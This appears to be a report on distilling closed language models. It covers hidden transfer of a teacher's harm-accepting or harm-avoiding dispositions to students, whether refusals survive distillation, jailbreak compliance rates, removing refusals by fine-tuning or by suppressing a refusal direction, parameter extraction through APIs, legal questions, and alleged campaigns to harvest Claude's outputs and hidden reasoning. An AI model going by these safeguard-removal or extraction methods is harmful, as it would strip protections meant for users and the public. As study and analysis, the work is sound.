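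Later studies have examined how strong the effect is. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) focuses on refusals and notes that the original work didn't establish how transfer grows as the teacher's safety gets worse. Other studies have found transfer through ordinary prose and between model families. Tang and Yen cite an experiment in which unsafe behaviour passed between families through records of agents' work, even though the researchers had cleaned the records first.

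### A disposition that crossed model families

Tang and Yen tested whether such transfer also happens in ordinary distillation, with correct answers to ordinary questions. They trained two variants of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending with a decision that could harm people. One variant learned to accept the harm and the other to avoid it. The training barely affected either variant's general ability or responses to openly harmful requests.

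Both variants and the original model then answered the same science and technical questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained students from three base models on each set of answers.

To measure the result, they used ManagerBench, in which an AI agent has to choose between meeting a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model chose to avoid the harm, as a percentage:

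| Model tested | Original Qwen3-32B | Harm-accepting variant | Harm-avoiding variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 50.6 | 24.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on its answers | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on its answers | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

Ministral-8B, the third student, followed the same pattern. Training on their teacher's solutions to exam questions therefore moved the students towards its attitude to risk. Those trained by the harm-avoiding teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk, so part of the change was a general increase in caution.

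About 2% of the words and symbols in the answers accounted for a disproportionate part of the effect. At these positions, the other teacher would have written something different, often an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions barely reduced the gap for Qwen and did not reduce it for Granite. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap, so a developer couldn't expect to find the problem by searching the text for suspicious content.

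The effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, and Granite showed little difference between the three sets of answers. They don't know why. They also created the contrast deliberately, so two commercial teachers may differ less. The choice of teacher made no consistent difference to results on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. A student can therefore pick up some of its teacher's attitude to risk without learning when to refuse.

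This result weakens the argument that a different base model protects a student from hidden traits. It also suggests that a careful closed teacher could pass on some of its caution. But the data consisted of answers to exam questions, and the teacher was an open model, so the size of the effect in conversations with GPT or Claude is unknown.

### Anthropic's claims about copied models

Anthropic has made some of the strongest public claims that safeguards are lost in distillation, and its wording changed during 2026. In February, it wrote that models distilled without permission were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated more strongly that the safeguards "do not transfer". By October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that developers had in practice released such models "without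 proportionally robust safeguards".

The October wording is the easiest to defend, because it describes what companies released without saying why. The September statement is true by definition if it refers to the filters and account checks that Anthropic runs around Claude. If it refers to the refusals Claude learned in training, it is a claim that an experiment could test. Studies of other models make it plausible that most refusals would be lost if the transcripts contained few of them, but they don't show that nothing would carry over.

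In the September report, Anthropic also claims that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even if the transcripts contain little about either subject. Its explanation is that distillation improves general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. If so, a provider could not prevent the problem just by blocking dangerous questions.

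Anthropic refers to its own research for this claim but gives no data, method or model names. It gives no evidence for the claim that safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic is also a party to the dispute, since it competes with the companies it accuses and has called on governments to act. It has the access needed to test whether safeguards transfer, because it can distil Claude freely and has seen what its competitors collected. Publishing results for one student model before and after distillation would let others judge the claim without revealing anything dangerous.

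Tang and Yen offer some independent support for the general idea. They trained their students only on science and technical questions, but students of the Qwen teachers also improved on eight subjects that were not in the training data. However, the students mostly stayed close to their original scores on GPQA Diamond, the test of advanced science. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to work through multiple-choice questions.

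As with the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, better reasoning does not give a model knowledge it lacks, so a small model may not know enough biology to become dangerous. The concern is more serious for leading Chinese companies' large models, which start with far more knowledge.

A service's filters and monitoring do not appear in transcripts, but they can still limit what a student learns directly by affecting which answers the transcripts contain. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, which has stronger filters in that area, and eventually gave up. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

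### Tests of open models

Outside tests can show how safe an open model is, but not why. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

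The gap is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model. It can't show that refusals were lost in distillation, because CAISI did not compare DeepSeek's model with a version trained without another company's outputs. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training. Developers that copy abilities from a closed model still need to do their own safety training, though nothing forces them to do it.

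*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of distillation because it uses Chinese-language tests to compare the six Qwen and Llama students of DeepSeek-R1 with the models they started from. The students were about 2% less accurate at identifying risky content, but they gave fewer harmful responses. Additional safety training then improved both results. Distillation therefore need not make a student worse on every measure of safety, though R1 is an open teacher with modest safeguards, and a more cautious teacher might have a different effect.

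Users of an open model can undo any safety behaviour it inherits. Training on harmless instructions with LoRA, on four consumer graphics cards, raised the Gemma student's rate of complying with SORRY-Bench's requests from 16% to 51%. Someone who wanted to remove refusals could choose more effective data.

A model's refusals can sometimes be suppressed without further training. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* explains that refusal can correspond to a single direction in a model's internal activations, which anyone able to change those activations can suppress. This works less cleanly in reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removing the direction increased harmful compliance but also damaged the models' general abilities. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can also leave out any filter its developer recommends.

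## What terms of use forbid and whom they bind

To collect a closed model's answers, a developer normally opens an account and accepts the provider's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid their customers to build competing models this way, although none of them claims to own the answers. This table compares OpenAI's agreement for business customers, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*:

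| Contract | What customers may not do | Exceptions in the clause | Who owns the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 version | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Private classifiers and similar tools; customising OpenAI's own models | The customer |
| Anthropic | Use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | The customer, if it complies with the terms |
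| Google, May 2025 version | "develop models that compete with the Services" | None | Google makes no claim |

This report takes its account of Google's position on ownership from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), the most thorough legal study of these clauses. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford.

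None of the three clauses makes an exception for research. A university team that wants to train a chat model on Claude's answers needs Anthropic's approval, or has to argue that its model doesn't compete with Claude. The clauses don't define competing, so it's unclear whether a small model built for experiments would count. Other uses are safer. A company can have GPT label its customers' complaints and train a classifier on the labels, as long as it keeps the classifier to itself. It can also use GPT's answers to fine-tune a model within OpenAI's service, but the resulting model isn't open.

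Unlike the others, Anthropic's clause also forbids customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to build a competing model.

### What has changed since 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) already barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It has since added the exceptions, and its ban on reverse engineering now explicitly covers model extraction. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms had nearly the same clause as the current version but did not ban reselling the service.

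Google at first barred customers from using its generative AI services to develop machine learning models of any kind (*Generative AI Additional Terms of Service*, 2023). A year later, its Gemini API terms barred only the development of models that compete with the API or with Google AI Studio, the company's tool for developers.

Some developers of open models have imposed broader restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, from July 2023, forbade using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Henderson and Lemley record that Meta dropped this ban a year later with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama".

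DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and stated that users may distil the model to train others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A developer who uses one of these models as a teacher avoids most of the legal questions below but gives up any advantage the closed models have. The student's base model may still come with conditions. For instance, DeepSeek's own Llama-based students remain subject to Meta's licence.

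### One dataset's journey to a stranger

UltraChat shows how the restriction weakens as data passes from one party to another. Ding and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate it, so whoever held the account had a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could have argued that training UltraLLaMA breached that contract, and the team could have replied that a research model took no business from ChatGPT.

The team then published UltraChat under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not pass on OpenAI's terms. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that this is legitimate, because users own the output they receive and can license it as they wish, and OpenAI's restrictions do not bind people who later receive the data. That is a fair account of later recipients' position, but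 an open licence can't release the original customer from its own promise to OpenAI.

Zephyr's developers, at the AI company Hugging Face, then filtered UltraChat and published the result, again under the MIT licence. Downloading UltraChat created no contract between them and OpenAI. However, they also used GPT-4 to score their models, so they presumably had their own OpenAI account.

Whether that account matters depends on the wording of the terms. The 2023 ban applied to "output from the Services", which could include output that someone else had requested. In the 2025 agreement, "Output" means answers to the customer's own input, and OpenAI states that answers generated for other users are not the customer's Output. Taken literally, the current ban does not stop a customer from training on transcripts that another customer generated.

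Someone who downloads the filtered conversations and trains a commercial chatbot on them, without ever opening an OpenAI account, has not agreed to OpenAI's terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that a contract binds only the people who made it, whereas intellectual property rights apply against everyone.

A provider would have a better case if the stranger had arranged for the customer to collect the data, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that a customer who ran queries for someone else would breach typical terms. Anthropic's ban on supporting third parties seems to cover this situation. The ban strengthens Anthropic's claim against the customer but gives Anthropic no contract with the stranger, who may be the only one with money or a competing product.

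Xu and colleagues set tighter conditions for Baize, releasing its models and data "for research purposes only". The team chose this limit itself, and it satisfies OpenAI's terms only if a research model doesn't compete with OpenAI. The limit would also be hard to enforce on the data. To act against a company that trained a commercial chatbot on Baize's conversations, the team would need either a contract with the company or copyright in the conversations. A notice beside a download may not create a contract, and copyright is doubtful because ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversations, starting from other people's questions. The team might have a claim to the selection and arrangement of the collection, but that would give little protection to any one conversation. The limit on the models was easier to justify, since Meta had licensed the original LLaMA for research only.

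### Suing for breach of contract

When Henderson and Lemley wrote their study, providers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had asked a court for damages or an injunction. No court seems to have ruled since then on a ban on training competing models. Even if such disputes become common, public rulings may remain rare, because OpenAI and Anthropic require private arbitration for most disputes with business customers. Either company can still ask a court to order a customer to stop.

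The provider's most direct option is to sue the customer for breach of contract. US courts usually enforce terms that a customer has clicked to accept, and a developer who pays for API access can hardly deny having had the chance to read them. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a data company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, is a precedent of sorts. For years hiQ had a court order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it, but in 2022 a federal judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

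The greatest obstacle is copyright preemption. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state rules that create equivalent rights. If Congress left some material free for anyone to copy, a company may not be able to take it back with a contract. Appeals courts in different regions disagree about when this happens, and Henderson and Lemley compare three cases:

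- **ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996).** Zeidenberg bought a collection of telephone listings on disc, which came with a licence forbidding commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence even if copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, so it isn't equivalent to a copyright.
- **ML Genius v. Google (2022).** Genius, a website of song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. The Second Circuit dismissed the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is the business of copyright law.
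- **X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024).** X sued a company that collected and sold public posts. Judge Alsup, in California, held that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and that this conflicted with the purposes of federal law.

Henderson and Lemley regard Genius as almost the same situation as distillation, since a provider that doesn't own its model's answers is trying to control what others make from them. They also think a ban on competing models meets every part of Judge Alsup's reasoning. It extends control over text that copyright leaves free, it takes back rights that providers tell users they have, and it removes the fair use defence on which the providers themselves rely. (Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying of protected works without permission.)

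The comparisons are useful but imperfect. Google displayed the copied lyrics, whereas a student model is not a copy of its training transcripts. The posts in X's case were already public, but a teacher's answers exist only because a customer asked for them and agreed to pay. Judge Alsup also distinguished X's standard terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. A rival laboratory with an API account is a sophisticated customer, but it usually accepts the standard terms.

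It might also help providers to describe their clauses as restricting learning, which copyright does not cover, rather than copying. They could draw on McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026), which presents AI contracts as a workaround that settles who may benefit from what is learned from a model, and argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from accumulated learning. A court might find the distinction unconvincing, because a developer can't train on a transcript without first copying it.

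Competition law creates another difficulty. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but Henderson and Lemley point out that courts are warier when it agrees to deal on condition that the other side doesn't compete. In 2024, a federal court in California let a claim go ahead that LinkedIn had given better access to its data to companies that agreed not to compete with it. California law mostly governs the contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2020 that courts should judge restraints between businesses by their overall effect on competition. A provider with many rivals would pass that test more easily than a dominant one.

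Finally, a provider that wins in court may not recover much. Anthropic's terms exclude claims for lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a lab paid Anthropic $53,000 for the replies in a dataset of UltraChat's size, and nothing else that year, it would apparently owe at most $53,000 even if it trained a successful competitor on them. In 2025, California's Supreme Court refused to let companies limit their liability for deliberate harm, but made no such exception for a simple breach of contract. A court order to stop using the data might therefore be worth more to Anthropic than damages.

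OpenAI's agreement puts the company in a stronger position. The exclusion of lost profits does not apply when a customer breaks the rules on use, and the 12-month limit does not apply to wilful misconduct. A lab that knowingly trained a competing model could owe OpenAI far more than the lab had paid, if OpenAI could prove how much business it had lost.

### Who owns the text

Copyright would suit providers better than terms of use, because it would also bind strangers who had never accepted any terms. Ross Intelligence, for example, wanted to build a legal search engine, but Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, refused to license its material to a competitor. Ross instead bought memos from another company, whose lawyers had drawn on Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in each case), and trained its system on the memos. In February 2025, a federal judge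 held that Ross had infringed the copyright in thousands of headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court has since ruled against Ross too, but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI.

Ross got its data through an intermediary with access to the source, much as a third party gets a distillation dataset. But people wrote Westlaw's headnotes, whereas a model writes a chatbot's answers, and US copyright law requires a human author. The Copyright Office will not register text that a machine produced from a prompt alone, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that an AI system cannot be an author. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) applies this rule to Anthropic's accusations against its rivals and suggests that learning from Claude's answers may not infringe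 copyright.

Simulated conversations are an especially weak basis for a copyright claim because, unlike ShareGPT conversations, they have no human author on either side, apart from any seed a person wrote. The developer who designed the prompts and selected the conversations probably has a better claim than the provider, but only to the prompts and the selection.

Other countries may give more protection. British law recognises copyright in some works that a computer generates without a human author, and gives it to whoever made the necessary arrangements. In 2023, a court in Beijing recognised a user's copyright in an image made with an AI model. But these rules might favour the user over the provider. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in the output to its customers. Anthropic does this only for customers who comply with its terms, so in a country where such rights exist, someone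 who trained a competitor on Claude's answers might not receive them.

### Secrets, hacking and unfair competition

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights can qualify, but the provider gives the model's answers to anyone who pays. US law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. Providers forbid it in their terms, but US courts disagree about whether such bans are enforceable.

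The scale of collection could affect whether copying a model's answers counts as theft of a trade secret. Compulife, a company that sells insurance quotes, let anyone look up a price on its website. Competitors used a program to copy millions of quotes, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that this could be theft of a trade secret, even though no single quote was secret. A provider could argue that millions of answers reveal a model's abilities in the same way. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, which the competitors partly reproduced, whereas a chat model generates each answer on request.

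Hidden reasoning is easier to defend as a secret because providers withhold it. Someone who tricks a model into revealing its full reasoning may be using improper means to obtain the secret. In a related dispute, OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' questions, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had used a false identity to gain access and then tried to make the chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. The complaint was about those instructions, not about training a student model on ordinary answers.

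Computer-misuse law applies poorly to distillation. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a system does not exceed it merely by using the information for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaking a website's terms is therefore not enough to violate the Act. On this reading, a paying customer who trains a student model in breach of the terms has still had authorised access. The provider has a stronger case if the customer returned after a ban or gained access by fraud.

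Some companies have instead claimed that unwanted data collection is trespass on their servers. California courts require the collection to have damaged the computers themselves or interfered with how they work. In late 2024, a court let X pursue a revised claim of this kind against Bright Data after X alleged that scraping had caused server failures. A provider that sells API access by the token would have more difficulty showing such harm, because its servers are doing the work the customer paid for.

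Unfair competition is the most natural description of the providers' complaint, but state-law unfair competition claims that are really about copying face the same preemption problem as contract claims. The Federal Trade Commission avoids this problem because it enforces a federal statute, and preemption affects only state law. In February 2025, Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the commission, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI output in violation of OpenAI's policies. The commission would still have to persuade a court that the practice is unfair.

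### Whether the bans are justified

Providers justify these terms mainly by pointing to their investment. A thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, quotes what appears to be Anthropic's explanation that customers who train competitors are "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors to our service". The economic argument is reasonable, because a provider has to recover the cost of research and failed experiments. If a competitor can get much of the result for the price of the answers, the provider has less reason to pay for the next model. Copyright and patents exist partly to solve this problem.

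Patents expire, copyright permits fair use, and legislators decide what each protects, but a ban in a provider's terms has none of these limits. Henderson and Lemley object that such a ban creates something like a copyright where none should exist, restrains competition and discourages honest research. The last objection applies to research on simulated conversations, because much of the early work used OpenAI's models as teachers. Researchers who follow a strict reading of the terms can't repeat or check that work with current closed models unless the provider agrees.

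The other argument for the bans is safety. If student models lose their teachers' refusals, an unrestricted market in them could make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. But a ban on competition is poorly suited to preventing this, because it applies to a competitor who gives the student thorough safety training and might not apply to a harmful model that doesn't compete with the provider's products. A rule requiring safety tests for every powerful model would address the danger more directly. Henderson and Lemley likewise want legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful, though they accept that weak contracts leave providers with fewer ways to prevent misuse in the meantime.

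Critics also accuse providers of a double standard for training their models on other people's writing, often without asking. In June 2025, Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Henderson and Lemley call it "an uncomfortable asymmetry" that providers could use the world's data while controlling what others do with their models' output. The comparison is even less favourable to providers because the books were protected by copyright and model output generally isn't.

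Providers can fairly reply that their customers agreed to terms, while most authors on the web never asked readers to agree to any. But some websites do have user agreements, and Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly collecting users' posts in breach of its own. A provider defending such a case has good reason to argue that copyright law overrides the website's terms, but winning on that ground would weaken its own ban on distillation. Henderson and Lemley think this conflict of interest helps explain why providers have been slow to sue.

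A ban can deter people even if no court would uphold it, since few students or small companies will risk a lawsuit to find out. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, see limited potential in rules that only strengthen users' consent, and propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such a law would make providers consider whether a doubtful clause was worth including.

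### Disclosing synthetic data in Europe

The European Union's AI Act can require a developer to disclose that it trained on another model's answers, but does not settle whether it may do so. Companies that place general-purpose models, including open ones, on the European market must publish a summary of their training data, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025.

One part of the template covers synthetic data that the developer generated with AI, or had others generate, including for distillation. The developer must state whether it used such data and what type, such as text or images. It must also name any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data, and give some information about any other models it used to produce it. The developer does not have to publish the prompts or transcripts, or show that the teacher model's owner gave permission.

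The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that don't comply.

Many student models fall outside these rules. According to the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on chat transcripts rarely comes close. Developers may also be able to leave a downloaded dataset such as UltraChat out of the section on synthetic data, because they didn't generate it. It would count as a public dataset, and the template requires developers to name only the large ones, so ChatGPT might never appear in the summary.

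The requirement is more awkward for large developers that collect their own transcripts. If such a developer trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, it must either name Claude, which gives Anthropic evidence for a claim, or publish a false summary and risk a fine.

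## Reported large-scale campaigns and governments' responses

American AI companies and officials accuse several Chinese developers of training models on very large numbers of answers from closed models. They often call this model theft, although the student's developer never obtains the teacher model. The technical term is model extraction, which means copying a model's function or its parameters by querying it without the owner's permission. Distilling conversations copies some of the function. Other researchers have tried to recover the parameters, which takes different queries.

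### Recovering a model's parameters

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues showed that some commercial services revealed their models one equation at a time. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can rearrange this as

$$w\cdot x+b = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

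which is a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant $b$. With $d+1$ suitable queries, a customer can solve for all of them. The copy then gives the same answer as the original to every input, including inputs the customer never tried.

Large language models have far too many parameters to recover in full, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes how to recover the last layer through an API. This layer multiplies an internal list of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$ that has a row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the resulting scores vary in only $h$ independent ways. Carlini and colleagues counted these to find $h$, then worked out $W$ up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, where $h$ was 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI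 and Google changed their APIs in response.

One layer of a model can't answer questions on its own, so these results are of little use to someone who wants a chatbot. Distillation produces a student model that can answer questions, although it recovers none of the teacher's parameters and the student can have a different size and design. Distillation counts as model extraction only if the teacher's owner has not permitted it, so DeepSeek's training of smaller models on its own R1 does not count.

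### The accusations since 2025

OpenAI began complaining publicly about distillation in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026, it sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models". The same week, Google reported a campaign against Gemini that used more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

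In February 2026, Anthropic said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleges that the companies used false identities and resellers to get around its restrictions.

A disclosure in June added Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic accused seven companies and gave counts for five of them:

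| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them Alibaba's. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The periods also differ too much to rank the companies by their totals. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gave no counts for the other two companies, MiniMax and SenseTime.

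OpenAI described a new case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign began in early July and aimed to obtain the model reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI said that nobody had broken its encryption or reached stored user conversations. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this. By 20 November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI was presenting the practice as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

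### How much text an exchange represents

UltraChat, which an academic team published in 2023, is the largest of the early open datasets. Its roughly 1.5 million conversations average 3.8 turns, so they contain about 5.6 million of the teacher's replies. Anthropic gives the same figure for Xiaomi's requests and its exchanges, so an exchange appears to be one request with its reply. On that basis, Anthropic's September total of 190 million exchanges is 34 times UltraChat, and its February total is three times UltraChat. Comparing exchanges with conversations instead would inflate the September ratio to nearly 130. UltraChat contains more replies than Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and DeepSeek together in February 2026.

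Even this comparison is rough, because an exchange can be any length. The Interconnects newsletter estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, which works out to 9,000 to 24,000 tokens per exchange, compared with fewer than 400 per UltraChat turn. Counting exchanges may therefore greatly understate how much text the companies collected.

However, an agent that fixes a bug may send a new request after every command it runs. If a typical task took 50 requests, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about three million tasks. Some exchanges also produced no new answers for a student model to learn from. For example, Anthropic attributed three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to tidy up text it had already collected. In some earlier requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement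 learning.

### Which campaigns distilled conversations

Most of the reported activity differs from the methods behind Baize and UltraChat. Alibaba and Zhipu mainly wanted Claude's reasoning on programming and other long tasks. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a reselling business to collect such transcripts itself.

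Xiaomi's campaign comes closest to training on simulated conversations. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved conversations and coding sessions between its own MiMo models and their users, replayed them to Claude, and used the results for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi also had Claude write both the developer's request and the model's response. This is self-chat, the method used for Baize three years earlier. Anthropic does not say how many of the 400,000 exchanges were of this kind, but even all of them would make up only 0.2% of the September total.

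Replaying users' sessions could have an advantage over self-chat if Claude wrote the next reply after several of MiMo's own. The examples would then show how a stronger model continues from MiMo's mistakes, which ordinary transcripts rarely show. Anthropic's account is not detailed enough to establish whether Xiaomi did this.

Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly went further by forwarding live requests to Claude, so customers who had chosen one of these companies' models received Claude's answers without being told. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded about 30,000 requests a day, or an eighth of its average daily traffic to Claude between May and July. DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools.

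Forwarding produces the same kind of data as ShareGPT, in which a real person reacts to the teacher's actual replies. The companies had real users, so they didn't need a user simulator. University teams rarely have a popular chatbot, so the lack of real conversations, which led to the use of simulated users, remains a problem mainly for small developers.

### Harm to the people whose messages were forwarded

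Customers whose requests went to Claude had not chosen to make them public, unlike people who posted their conversations on ShareGPT, even if those people did not expect anyone to train a model on them. Anthropic reports that the forwarded and replayed material included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Much of it came through routing services, which let customers reach many companies' models from one account and are popular in the United States and Europe. In Xiaomi's case, Anthropic found no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

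Some of the messages were very sensitive. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords while using what they believed was Moonshot's Kimi. A contractor handling data for a Russian government agency exposed login details for a database through DeepSeek. Another Kimi user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records that tracked one person, who may never have used a chatbot, past hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

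Forwarding harms users by sending their information to a company they did not choose, in a country whose laws they may not have considered. In these cases the information was actually exposed, because Anthropic's investigators examined the conversations. If the recipient of the replies then trains on a conversation, the student may also memorise details from it, and deleting the transcript will not remove them from the student's weights. If the student is an open model, anyone can download the weights and look for those details.

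Anthropic thinks the practice is probably inconsistent with privacy law and the companies' own terms. It has an interest in making its competitors look untrustworthy, but the objection would be valid no matter who owned the teacher model. Using simulated users avoids most of this harm because no customer writes the messages.

### Checking the joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy.

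Some of the details cannot be right as written. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed teachers came later:

| Teacher models on the list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Spring 2025 |
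| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any OpenAI release. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, including R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.1 that August. The agencies may have grouped these under the original names, which would explain some of the dates, but not how DeepSeek could have used GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025.

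Other claims by the agencies have similar problems. They name Gemini 3 Pro as one of the models MiniMax used to improve M2, but Google released it about three weeks after M2 came out, so its answers could only have helped later versions. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's teacher models, although it is an open model whose licence lets anyone use it. Finally, they claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report from the same month describes Moonshot's use of Opus models, but the only attempt to use Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic did not publish, so this discrepancy is not necessarily an error.

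The campaigns may still have happened despite these mistakes, and Anthropic's more specific account supports several of the accusations. But the agencies' list of teacher models can't support their claim that distillation was central to the original V3 and R1, since most of those teachers did not exist yet. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report does state that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research.

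### Replies from China and doubts about the counts

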